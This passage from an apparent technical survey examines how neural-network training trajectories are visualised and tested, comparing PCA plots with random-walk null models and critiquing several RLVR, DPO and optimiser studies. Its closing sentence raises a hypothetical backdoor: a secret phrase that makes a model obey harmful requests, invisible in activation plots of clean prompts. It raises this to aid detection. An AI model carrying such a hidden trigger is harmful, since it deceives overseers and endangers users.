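Random axes fail because they are almost at right angles to the run, as explained at the end of the landscape section. Li and colleagues drew a run this way and got a tiny scribble that was visible only after extreme magnification. Using the line from start to finish as one axis and a random direction as the other is more misleading, because the plot looks informative but shows a nearly straight path whatever the real shape. In a model with 8 billion weights, a path that bows out sideways by half the distance between its ends would typically appear to bow by only about 0.000005 of that distance.

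Li and colleagues recommended PCA instead, with every checkpoint measured from the final one. For VGG-9, the first two axes captured between 40% and 90% of the variation. They concluded that the path lies in very few dimensions and linked this to wide, nearly convex regions of the loss landscape. However, they didn't calculate how much variation two axes would capture for a path without any structure, which is needed to judge whether 40% to 90% is a lot.

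Many plots add the loss as a coloured background, and a checkpoint's distance from the page matters there too. In *GradVis*, the height of the path is the loss of the projected model, which may differ from the loss of the real checkpoint. Liu (2026), in *Loss landscape visualization 1*, proposed a remedy for small networks. The method computes the loss around each checkpoint on a small plane through the real weights, spanned by the run's current velocity and acceleration. It then blends these planes into one surface, giving nearby ones more weight. This restores local detail, but a point on the blended surface no longer corresponds to one particular model.

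*GradVis* recommends a third kind of axis, the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. These axes aren't fitted to the run's path the way PCA axes are, so a smooth path along them is harder to dismiss as an artifact. They may capture only a small part of the movement, though, so the plot should state how much it shows.

t-SNE is a poor choice for a path. It evens out differences in density, so if the learning rate falls tenfold halfway through a run, the short steps of the second half will tend to look about as long as the earlier ones. It can also break a continuous path into separate clumps. UMAP, a related method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network, likewise doesn't reliably preserve distances. Both methods also need more points than many runs provide. A perplexity of 30 makes no sense for 10 checkpoints.

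*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) includes a t-SNE plot of weights before and after DPO. Each dot represents the weights of one neuron in the query matrix of a model's first layer, rather than a checkpoint. The neurons look more densely packed along the vertical axis after DPO, which the researchers interpret as a sign of collapse. But t-SNE doesn't preserve density, and its axes have no meaning of their own.

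Yang and colleagues' better evidence is a number computed from the full weights. They scale every neuron's weight vector to length 1, then add up one divided by the distance between each pair of neurons, counting each pair in both orders. Each count adds 0.71 for two neurons at right angles and 1 for two at 60 degrees, so crowding raises the total. In the first two layers, SFT lowered this total and DPO raised it, more so when β was smaller. The total shows a change within a matrix, but not the path that led there.

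### Tables of cosines

A researcher can also skip the projection, convert the inner products in the table to cosines, and colour each cell by its value. This gives the relative trajectory map that Singh and colleagues defined. Every cell is exact, however many dimensions the path uses. The map discards the lengths, so a plot of each checkpoint's distance from the start should accompany it.

Values in such a map can be high even when the steps point in different directions, because later checkpoints contain all the movement of earlier ones. In the toy run, the cosine between checkpoints 2 and 3 is 2/√6, or 0.82, although no two steps point the same way. Singh and colleagues derive the general rule for a walk whose steps are all at right angles to each other. If the steps also have equal length, the cosine between the positions after s and t steps is √(s/t), where t is the larger number. The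 cosine between the halfway point and the end point of such a walk is 0.71, and the average over the whole map is two thirds.

A falling learning rate raises this baseline. Singh and colleagues' main ResNet-50 run lasted 90 passes through the data, with the learning rate cut to a tenth after 30 passes and again after 60. A directionless walk with those step sizes would have an average cosine of about 0.82. Singh and colleagues compared maps of real runs with a simulated walk whose steps also shrank, and found that directions agreed more in the real runs. For ResNet-50 trained with AdamW, the average cosines ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. If those runs used the same schedule, the lowest average was no higher than a directionless walk's.

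### What PCA draws when there is no signal

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA would show if training were purely a random walk, in which each step points in a new random direction. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, such steps are almost at right angles to one another. With steps of length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The whole table of inner products can therefore be written down without training a model. The toy run's table had exactly this form.

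For a long walk, let u be the fraction of the run completed. The eigenvectors become smooth curves f(u), and taking the second derivative of the eigenvector equation gives λ·f″ = −f. The solutions are sines and cosines. Centring forces the curve to be flat at both ends, which leaves only cosines. If one measures from the starting point and doesn't centre, the curve starts at zero and is flat only at the end, which leaves sines:

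```
               curve on axis k        λ_k              sum of all λ    share of axis k
centred        cos(kπu)               1/(kπ)²          1/6             6/(π²k²)
not centred    sin((k−½)πu)           1/((k−½)π)²      1/2             2/(π²(k−½)²)
```

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved the centred case, and the other follows from the same equation. The first axis gets 6/π² of the variation with centring and 8/π² without it:

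| | Centred | From the start, not centred |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 61% | 81% |
| Second axis | 15% | 9% |
| First two axes | 76% | 90% |
| Straight-line fit to the first coordinate | R² = 0.99 | R² = 0.96 |

R² is the share of a curve's variation that a straight line accounts for. For the uncentred case, the calculation is:

```
c(u)  =  sin(πu/2)

variance of u              1/12            =  0.0833
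variance of c              1/2 − (2/π)²    =  0.0947
covariance of u and c      4/π² − 1/π      =  0.0870

R²  =  0.0870² / (0.0833 · 0.0947)  =  0.96
```

In a PCA, one direction can therefore explain 81% of a run, and the model can appear to move along it almost linearly, even when the run had no overall direction. Li and colleagues found that two axes explained 40% to 90% of the variation in their training paths. A random walk would give 76% or 90%, depending on whether they centred the data, so some of their paths were more spread out across directions than a random walk.

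The shape on the page is equally predictable. Since cos(2πu) = 2·cos²(πu) − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so the path is a parabola. Other pairs of axes give other regular loops and waves, known as Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projected paths followed these curves closely.

A turning point in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that training entered a new phase. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives this warning about its own plots, which track a model's outputs rather than its weights. The paper treats one trend as meaningful only because it also appears in the loss on unfamiliar data. The flattening at the end of the uncentred curve is equally weak evidence of convergence, because it appears wherever the recording stops. If the walk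 ran twice as long, a new PCA would move the flat part to the new end.

*GradVis* concludes that PCA paths are useless because they always look the same. That goes too far, since a real run can depart from the null model in ways that one can measure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein considered several such departures:

- **Drift.** If every step also contains a small constant push, the first axis picks out its direction and the remaining axes still look like a walk. Over 1,000 steps, a push only 4.5% as long as the random part of each step contributes as much variation as all the randomness together. The first axis then holds about 80% of the centred variation.
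- **A basin.** Suppose each step also pulls the weights 1% of the way back to a minimum. After about 50 steps, the walk settles at a distance of about seven step lengths from the minimum and wanders around it without ever reaching it. The variation is then spread more evenly over the axes.
- **Momentum.** Carrying over part of the previous step doesn't change the shares in a long walk.

For ResNet-50, they found that the training path resembled a random walk with strong drift. The first axis captured more of the variance than it would in a pure random walk, especially at the end of training, and the other axes captured about as much as the null model predicts.

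The null model should also match the run's step sizes. If a walk takes equal steps for the first half of a recording and then stops, its first axis holds 73% of the centred variation instead of 61%. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies paths traced while compressing text into a few vectors, built a matched null for each path by shuffling the lengths of the real steps and giving each a random direction. For its smaller models, the real paths were only slightly lower-dimensional than these walks. For a training run it's better to keep the lengths in their original order, because shuffling removes the learning-rate schedule.

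Individual weights need a different baseline. In a pure random walk, a straight line fits a single weight's path with an average R² of only about 0.44, because there is no averaging over other weights. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports values near 0.8 for RLVR and around 0.4 for SFT. By this measure alone, only the SFT run looks like a random walk.

### A backbone of 80 per cent

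*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) shows how easily a researcher can mistake this baseline for a discovery. Xu trained a language model with 51 million weights on simple stories for 10,000 steps, saved it every 200 steps, and applied PCA to each of the eight blocks, measuring from the start of training without centring. The first axis held 78% to 81% of the variation in every block for both random seeds. Xu called this direction the backbone and the run "overwhelmingly one-dimensional", but a random walk would put 81% of the variation on its first axis.

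Xu also repeated the analysis after scaling every checkpoint's displacement to length 1. The first two axes then held about 71% and 12%. The null model, solved for a table of cosines, gives 69% and 13%, so these percentages are no evidence for a backbone. The close match doesn't prove that the run was a random walk, because its learning rate varied and a different process could give similar shares.

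Xu also argues that the updates between checkpoints line up with the backbone, with cosines of 0.15 to 0.32 early in training, whereas the gradients of single batches don't. But the backbone was computed from those same updates by PCA. If 50 updates of equal length are all at right angles, any axis made from them must have a typical cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14, with each one. For the first axis of a walk, the cosine is about 0.2 at the start, and only the highest of Xu's cosines are clearly above that. The gradients Xu tested weren't used to compute the backbone, so they needn't align with it.

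A result that Xu presents as a limitation of the backbone is stronger evidence of structure. The main direction of steps 1 to 4,000 had a cosine of 0.32 with that of steps 4,000 to 10,000, which Xu describes as a turn of 71 degrees. Two separate stretches of a random walk in 25 million dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.0002, so the two parts of this run clearly had something in common. One possible cause is weight decay, which was strong in this run and gradually shrinks whatever earlier steps have added.

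Xu reports that replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent removes the backbone. This is also puzzling, because the first axis accounted for about 100% of the variation in the gradient descent runs. Those runs followed a straighter path than the AdamW run, although their models learned far less.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) compared the training runs of tiny transformers learning arithmetic with simulated random walks. With centring, the first axis held 68% to 83% of the variation in the training runs, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random walks. This rules out a random walk of the kind simulated. But the share varies so little between random walks in many dimensions that even a small excess amounts to many standard deviations. A weak drift or shrinking steps could explain the lowest share, 68% compared with 61% for a random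 walk.

### Tests that a random walk would fail

The table of inner products is enough for two simple checks. The first is the angle between successive updates, which is 90 degrees in a random walk, smaller if the run keeps going the same way, and larger if it partly reverses. For ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues found that the angle between the updates from successive passes through the data soon rose above 90 degrees, so the run was oscillating. The angle fell below 90 degrees after each cut in the learning rate.

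The other check is how fast the distance grows. Over D steps, a random walk moves in proportion to √D and a steady drift in proportion to D. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compared three matrices from one layer with a random walk in which each step moves every weight by the learning rate. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the matrices moved 0.65 times as far as the walk early in pretraining and 0.30 times as far late in pretraining. A different assumed step size would change these ratios, but they would still fall. Successive steps increasingly cancelled one another, as they would in a basin.

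**Held-out prediction** is a more demanding test. It fits a line to the first part of a run and uses that line to predict later checkpoints. In a random walk, past steps contain no information about the direction of future ones. If the straight line from the start to the halfway point is doubled to predict the end, the squared error will be twice as large as if the prediction were no further movement. A forecast that is more accurate than using the last observed checkpoint as the prediction is therefore evidence of drift.

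Wei, Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on RLVR in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026). They found one direction per matrix from the early steps, extended the movement along it and scored the predicted models on mathematics problems. These scores are better evidence than the straightness of the coefficients, because the reported R² is above 0.98 and a random walk would give 0.96. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) used the first 10 checkpoints to predict the next 5 and found that part of the model didn't follow a straight line.

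Repeating a run with different seeds separates the effects of the training data and loss from those of chance. Two independent random walks from the same starting point end up nearly at right angles. If two equally long updates each consist of a shared part and unrelated noise, their cosine is the shared part's fraction of the squared norm. Altaf's two DPO runs had a cosine of 0.084, so by this calculation they shared only about 8% of their squared norm. With LoRA, the runs must also start from the same matrix A, or the cosine will understate what they share.

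Seeds matter even more in a plot that compares two methods. PCA on two unrelated walks from the same checkpoint shows two arms spreading apart, which is also how the plot would look if DPO and PPO led the model in different directions. Showing that the method makes the difference requires several runs of each, and the arms from one method must lie closer to each other than to the arms from the other.

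The last test is to run the projected checkpoints. This means keeping only a checkpoint's position along the first few axes, adding back the starting weights and measuring the resulting model's performance. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) did this with small transformers trained on arithmetic. Two to six axes were enough to rebuild a final model with over 95% of the original accuracy, but reaching 99% took more than 30 axes in some cases.

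Rebuilding the final model is the easy version of this test. Even in a random walk, the first uncentred axis keeps a large part of the later checkpoints:

| Fraction of the run completed | Share of the checkpoint's squared distance from the start that the first axis keeps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 100% | 81% |

A projection that keeps 81% of an update will probably keep much of its effect on behaviour, whether or not the axis has any special meaning, so early checkpoints are a better test. If a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through a run loses most of its update in the projection but still behaves like the original checkpoint, the axis has captured something that a random walk's first axis would not. The discarded part also needs testing, by adding it alone to the starting weights. If it produces the same behaviour, the projection omits part of the explanation.

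## What recorded training runs show

When a reward model keeps learning alongside the policy, preference training changes two sets of weights. Galatolo and colleagues recorded both. Most other recordings come from RLVR runs on mathematics, where a fixed program scores the outputs and only the policy's weights change.

### A policy and its reward model

Galatolo and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 preferences between pairs of answers. In each round, they trained the policy against the current reward model. The policy then wrote two answers to each prompt, and the larger model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picked the better one. They then trained the reward model on these choices. Refreshing the reward model after every 5% of the data made training unstable, but refreshing it after every 20% worked. The policy and the reward model both used LoRA with rank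 64 on every linear layer.

The study compares RLOO with online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model helps determine which one counts as preferred. PPO was the original plan, but the model collapsed into producing only end-of-text markers.

In the three-dimensional t-SNE and UMAP plots, the online DPO path looks orderly and the RLOO path looks erratic. Both projections can distort a path, so the measurements matter more than the plots. For most of the measurements, the researchers first used UMAP to convert each checkpoint into 10,000 numbers.

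| Policy compared with reward model | Online DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes disparity of the two paths | 0.767 | 0.832 |
| Angle, at every tenth iteration | 79° to 98° | 83° to 99° |
| Correlation of weight changes, same iterations | −0.50 to 0.19 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Distance correlation, average of the same iterations | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A **Procrustes disparity** measures how much the shapes of two paths differ. It is the mismatch left after centring both paths, scaling them to the same size and rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 for identical shapes to 1 for no match. Galatolo and colleagues interpret 0.767 as a notable but not extreme divergence between the policy and the reward model, and the higher figure for RLOO as weaker alignment between the two.

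But the rotation discards the directions the models moved in. If the policy passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the reward model through (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), the disparity is zero even though the paths are at right angles. Two independent random walks with equal steps in a space with very many dimensions would also have a disparity close to zero, because their tables of inner products are almost identical. A value of 0.767 therefore means that the paths differ in shape or timing, or that UMAP distorted them. The paper gives one value per method and no repeat runs, so the gap between 0.767 and 0.832 may be chance.

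Distance correlation measures any kind of dependence between two sets of numbers. The paper describes it as lower and more variable for RLOO than for online DPO, but the ten values listed for each method have the same average, and the online DPO values vary more.

The angles have a different problem, because they depend on the origin and UMAP's coordinates have no meaningful origin. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles from the origin. Adding 1 to every coordinate only shifts the picture, but the points become (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are 37 degrees apart. For both methods, the listed angles typically differ from 90 degrees by about 5 degrees. Random directions would typically differ by 0.57 degrees in 10,000 dimensions, and by 5 degrees in about 120 dimensions. UMAP wasn't needed to save memory either, since the exact angles can be calculated from inner products,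 one matrix at a time.

Galatolo and colleagues also compared the reward model's and the policy's updates in the original weights, for the whole model and layer by layer, and found them consistently orthogonal. They attribute this to the two objectives, since the reward model learns to judge text and the policy learns to write it. But the same result is expected by chance, because rank-64 LoRA adds about 45 million numbers to this model, and two random directions in a space of that size are typically within 0.01 degrees of a right angle.

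LoRA's random matrix A may also contribute to the orthogonality. The paper doesn't report whether the policy and the reward model started from the same A, or whether B and A were multiplied before the comparison. Different starting matrices can make even two SFT runs on the same data look almost unrelated. The comparison lacks a second policy run with a new seed as a control. If two policies were clearly more alike than a policy and a reward model, the orthogonality would be evidence about their objectives.

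### An optimiser designed from the recordings

The recordings led to ZOPrO, an optimiser that needs only the model's outputs and no gradients. It builds on an older method, SPSA, which shifts all the weights slightly along a direction z, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the results:

```
estimated gradient  =  ( J(θ + ε·z) − J(θ − ε·z) ) / 2ε  ·  z

ZOPrO's direction:   z  =  α·Δπ  +  √(1 − α²) · ‖Δπ‖ · u/‖u‖
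```

J is the objective and ε is a small number. SPSA draws z at random. In ZOPrO, Δπ is the policy's update from the previous round, and u is a random direction from which the algorithm has removed any component along the reward model's last update. α falls from 1 to 0 during each round. At α = 0.6, z is 0.6 times the previous update plus a random vector 0.8 times as long as that update.

Removing the reward model's direction can hardly matter. In 45 million dimensions, a random direction is already almost at right angles to it, so the removal takes away, on average, one part in 45 million of the random direction's squared length. Any benefit must come from reusing the policy's previous update. This reuse relies on the high similarity that Galatolo and colleagues also report between successive policy updates. That could be their most informative finding, because successive updates in a random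 walk would be at right angles, but they give no cosine for it.

| Task, one round | RLOO | ZOPrO |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | +0.50 reward in 5 hours | +0.25 in 80 minutes |
| Summarisation | +0.15 in 42 minutes | +0.17 in 14 minutes |
| Translation | +0.20 in 36 minutes | +0.15 in 6 minutes |

ZOPrO also needed less memory, 12 GB compared with 18.5 GB. The experiments don't include plain SPSA, so they can't show how much of this performance comes from the recorded patterns.

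### A straight line for every weight

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's value across a run's checkpoints and computed R², leaving out weights that never changed. In 12 RLVR runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. In an SFT run it was 0.43, close to the average of 0.44 for a random walk without drift.

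The SFT run is a poor comparison for the RLVR runs. It used the same base model according to the main text, but the table of results lists a different one, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The SFT learning rate was 0.001, 100 to 1,000 times as high as in the RLVR runs. If a model learns a small dataset quickly and its weights then wander, R² will be low whatever the loss function.

The controls within RLVR are better. All but the last row of this table use the same 1.5-billion-weight model and the same data:

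| RLVR run | Median R² |
|---|---|
| GRPO with AdamW, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.845 |
| Learning rate 0.000003 | 0.812 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 0.835 |
| Plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | 0.810 |
| GSPO, which scores whole answers instead of tokens | 0.752 |
| REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards over the whole batch | 0.732 |
| GRPO on Qwen3-8B without SFT beforehand | 0.868 |

The pattern therefore doesn't require AdamW or earlier SFT. Small weight changes don't explain it, because weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7.

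Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a sensible step in a failed solution counts as a mistake. They argue that such a signal drowns out rare patterns, leaving only frequent ones, and that these keep pushing the weights in the same direction. They also derive an approximation for the average gradient:

```
average gradient  ≈  √( p / (1 − p) ) · v
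```

Here p is the share of correct answers, and v is the average direction that makes correct answers more probable, measured at the start of training. As p rises from 20% to 80%, v stays fixed and the factor in front of it grows from 0.5 to 2.

The derivation supports a fixed direction but not the role of noise, because it concerns the average gradient, which would be the same if training had no noise. It also assumes that each answer's gradient hardly changes as the weights move, which is much of what the result is meant to explain.

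Wang and colleagues tested the role of noise more directly by reversing the sign of the SFT loss for randomly chosen tokens, so that the model sometimes trained away from the right answer. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell as they added more noise. Noise can therefore make paths straighter, but the increase closes less than half of the gap to the RLVR runs. Reversed signs also weaken the average signal, so the paths may have become straighter because the model learned more slowly. An SFT run with a learning rate as low as RLVR's would help separate these explanations.

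An R² of 0.8 is possible even when only half of the variation comes from steady movement. If the weights follow a random walk, straight lines explain 60% of the total variation pooled across all weights. That is higher than the average for single weights, because weights that wander far count for more in the pooled figure. If drift and randomness contribute equal variation, the share rises to 80%, and over a long run even a weak constant push produces enough drift for that. Wang and colleagues themselves report a correlation below 0.03 between single gradients and the main direction of the update.

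Rounding can raise R² too. If the checkpoints are in bf16, a weight may stay at one value for half the run and then jump to the next. A straight line fits this jump with an R² of 0.75, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.7 for strong linearity. One jump can't explain a median above 0.8, but it could increase the share of weights that pass the threshold.

### Predicting the rest of a run

Predicting later checkpoints from early ones is a harder test than R², because R² is computed from a line that was fitted using the end of the run.

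The simplest prediction stretches an early update. ExPO, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two checkpoints:

```
predicted weights  =  θ_early + α·(θ_early − θ_start)
```

If training has moved a weight from 2 to 2.2, the predicted weight at α = 0.5 is 2.3. ExPO is relevant to preference training because it was originally used to extrapolate from an SFT model past its aligned version, but it needs only these two endpoints and gives no information about the path between them.

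Wang and colleagues similarly drew a line through two RLVR checkpoints, from steps 0 and 300. The predicted models improved on AIME24, a mathematics competition, until about step 900 and then got worse. They therefore alternated prediction with training. With 20 real steps followed by 100 predicted ones, the model passed 38% after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed about 1,100. The best schedule they describe took 900 real steps to reach 40%, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

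Wei and colleagues used more of the early path. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and saved all 500 steps. Their method, RELEX, takes the updates from the first 75 or 100 steps, finds the one direction in each matrix that accounts for most of their variation, and fits a line to the movement along it. Continuing the line gives a predicted model for any later step. The last three columns below show predictions made from the same 15 to 20% of training:

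| MATH accuracy | Before training | Full GRPO | RELEX | Line through two checkpoints | ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.5% |

Much of the improvement came before the prediction began. For the smallest model, the RELEX version at step 100 scored 67.8%, so extending the line to step 500 added 3.8 of the 23.4 points gained in total. The headline results for the two smaller models also come from the best of four windows, and the other windows scored up to 1.9 points lower.

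Adding more directions per matrix made the predictions slightly worse. With five, accuracy at step 500 was 70.6% instead of 71.6%. Fitting a cubic curve instead of a line reduced accuracy to 0.1%, but this is little evidence about the run, because a cubic fitted to a short, noisy stretch usually extrapolates badly.

### The right score in the wrong place

RELEX predicts a model's score much better than its weights. For the smallest model, Wei and colleagues compared the predicted updates with the real ones. By step 500, the cosine between them had fallen to 0.35, and the predicted update was 2.7 times as long as the real one. This put the predicted model about 2.5 times as far from the real checkpoint as the untrained model was, so assuming no change at all would have predicted the weights better.

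These figures are close to what RELEX would produce on a random walk with equal steps. After 75 steps of length 1, the main direction holds 81% of the squared distance from the start. Later steps are at right angles to it, so its share of the update shrinks while the fitted line keeps rising:

```
position along the main direction at step 75     √(0.81 · 75)   =  7.8
cosine with the real update at step 500          7.8 / √500     =  0.35
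fitted line, continued to step 500               about 55
predicted length / real length                   55 / √500      =  2.5
```

The same calculation gives a null value for several other measurements in the paper:

| Measurement, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO run | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of predicted and real update, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| The same, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted length / real length, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
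| The same, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Cosine of the real update with the main direction of the whole run, step 100 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The same, highest value (near step 400) | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Share of the main direction among the top five, in one matrix | 81% | 84% |

The last three rows suggest that the real path was slightly less one-dimensional than a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's explanation for any high-dimensional walk is enough to account for the low rank that the paper presents as a special property of RLVR. The match doesn't prove that the run was random, and the cosines and lengths are averages over many matrices. But strong drift would have changed the cosines. If drift had contributed as much variation as randomness, which is roughly what an R² of 0.8 implies, the cosine at step 500 would have been about 0.54. Wang and colleagues used other models, so both studies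 may be right about their own runs.

A walk this random can still contain a weak, useful drift, and stretching the early update multiplies both the drift and the randomness. The prediction moved about 95% as far as real training did in the direction of the real update (2.7 × 0.35), and the rest of its movement was perpendicular to it. As the landscape plots showed, random sideways movement does little harm up to a point, so accuracy can still rise. Moving farther should break the model, and some predicted models did break. With a 50-step window, the predicted Qwen3-8B model fell to 22.7% at step 1,000, below the 73.9% it had before training. With a 125-step window, it still scored 85.6%.

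The accuracy results are good evidence that the early steps contain a direction that improves the model, but they don't show that later training follows that direction.

### How quickly the movement slows

If a model's weights moved steadily along a straight line, their distance from the starting point would grow in proportion to the number of training steps. In *SAF-OPD*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded this distance for Qwen3-4B while training it on mathematics with GRPO, with distillation from a larger teacher model, and with two combinations of both. They divided each update's norm by the norm of the original weights and averaged over the layers.

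| Training | Steps compared | Growth in distance | Steady line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50 to 300 | 1.6 times | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| Distillation | 10 to 100 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Both, fixed mixture | 10 to 300 | 4.8 times | 30 times | 5.5 times |
| Both, with distillation gradually reduced | 10 to 300 | 4.1 times | 30 times | 5.5 times |

None of these runs moved at a steady speed, and GRPO slowed even more than a random walk would. Either later steps partly undid earlier ones or the steps became shorter. The distances were also very small. After 300 steps of GRPO, the average update was 0.036% as long as the original weights.

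*PRISM* (2026) reports the same early concentration in longer reinforcement learning runs on two other model families, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H. The weights' distance from their starting values grew mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps and then levelled off. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400 of 960. Steady movement in a straight line would have covered 42% by then, and a random walk 65%.

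R² doesn't detect such slowing well. A weight that rose smoothly along the GRPO curve above, growing by a factor of 1.6 between steps 50 and 300, would still have an R² of about 0.89. The weights could therefore be slowing even if every one had a high R², and a prediction that assumed constant speed would then overshoot, as RELEX did.

### Paths drawn from a model's outputs

A path can also show changes in a model's predictions rather than its weights. *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives each checkpoint 10,000 coordinates, one for each text in a fixed collection. Each coordinate starts as the log-probability that the model assigns to the text. The paper then subtracts the model's average over all texts and, for each text, the average over all models. The squared distance between two models' coordinates approximates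 the KL divergence between the models.

Kishino and colleagues drew the pretraining of five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, on a single map. Rescaling or reordering a model's weights doesn't move its point on the map.

Late in pretraining, between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, while the distance between outputs grew much more slowly. Much of the late movement in the weights therefore had little lasting effect on predictions for the texts tested.

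Fine-tuning can change a model's predictions substantially while moving its weights only a short distance. The median divergence between a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and its base was 0.20 bits per byte of text, compared with about 0.11 between 410-million-weight Pythia models pretrained from different seeds. Yet the fine-tuned model usually stays close to its base in parameter space, whereas the two Pythia runs end at unrelated points. The comparison is rough, because the model sizes differ and the texts resemble pretraining data rather than conversations.

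The maps show pretraining as a spiral. Kishino and colleagues made them with t-SNE, then applied PCA to the later part of each path and found a circular pattern that repeats every 12,000 to 30,000 steps. PCA also produces loops and waves from a random walk, so researchers need to compare the spiral with a matched null model before treating it as a property of learning.

For RLVR, Wang and colleagues had the starting model write solutions to competition problems, then measured the probability each later checkpoint assigned to every token. The median R² of these log-probabilities was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, and "alternatively" steadily less. Extending the trend in the model's raw token scores raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.7%. This needs no further training, but two checkpoints must run side by side whenever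 the model writes an answer.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) measures the outputs of DPO training runs that reach the same final β by different routes. The runs end with different margins between right and wrong answers on a fixed set of questions, and the paper infers that their final weights differ too. That must be true, since identical weights would give identical margins, but the margins don't show how far apart the weights are. Runs that differ only in their random seed would also end at different weights, so the size of the effect means little without a comparison to such runs.

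### What to expect from a preference run

There is a theoretical reason to expect DPO to follow a more curved path than GRPO. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that gradients hardly change as the weights move, the same assumption that Wang and colleagues make for GRPO. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the DPO update is then a weighted sum with one term per preference pair:

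```
Δθ(T)  =  Σ_i  A_i(T) · Φ_i           A_i(T)  =  ∫ σ( −m_i(t) ) dt      from 0 to T
```

Φ_i is the direction that most increases the model's preference for the better answer in pair i, and m_i is how much more strongly the model prefers that answer than the reference model does. Each pair's contribution to the update is weighted by σ(−m_i). At the start every m_i is zero, so all pairs have equal weight. As the model learns a pair, that pair's weight falls towards zero, so the difficult pairs increasingly determine the direction of the update.

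With two pairs, Φ_1 = (3, 0) and Φ_2 = (0, 1), the weights first move along (3, 1), the sum of the two. The model learns the first pair quickly, after which the second contributes more and more. Sasaki and Sato show that, over very long training, the overall direction of the update approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin. Here that direction is (1, 3), which is 53 degrees from the initial one.

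The size of this turn depends in practice on the length of the run. In experiments with GPT-2 on 1,000 pairs, the 10% of pairs with the largest A_i at first accounted for about 11% of the total, close to an equal share. After 1,000 passes through the data, they accounted for 40 to 44%. Sasaki and Sato report that in models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the total also became concentrated on a small subset of pairs within three passes of full fine-tuning. Three passes is short enough for the bend to appear in an ordinary DPO run, although AdamW's rescaling could change its shape.

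These experiments track the influence of each pair, not the model's position. Wang and colleagues call it an open question whether their straight lines would appear in training with a learned reward model, and Wei and colleagues tested only GRPO on mathematics with Qwen models. Galatolo and colleagues recorded preference training, but with LoRA, and they didn't test how straight the paths were. None of these studies followed all of a model's weights through DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they don't test whether the RLVR pattern holds for preference training.

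A first test wouldn't need a new method or a large budget. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* describes DPO runs on Llama 3.1 8B with ten checkpoints each. Comparing the weight updates from the first and second halves of such a run would be enough to measure how much their direction changes, and a second run with a different seed would show how much of that change is noise.

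## Connecting a weight update to behaviour

An SVD splits an update into pieces, each with a strength σ, an output direction u and an input direction v. When a layer receives the activations x, one piece adds this to the layer's output:

```
(σ·u·vᵀ) · x   =   σ · (v·x) · u
```

The product v·x measures how much of the direction v the input contains. An input at right angles to v gets no change, and any other input gets a shift along u in proportion to v·x. The stronger piece of the toy update from the first section has σ = 0.3, u = (0.71, −0.71) and v = (0.71, 0.71):

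| Input x | v·x | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.12 | (0.45, −0.45) |
| (2, 1) | 2.12 | (0.45, −0.45) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −2.12 | (−0.45, 0.45) |

σ, u and v describe the effect of this piece on every input the layer could receive, whereas a plot of activations shows it only for the chosen prompts. If training taught a model to obey harmful requests that contain a secret phrase, a plot of prompts without the phrase may show nothing unusual, but the change is still in the weights.

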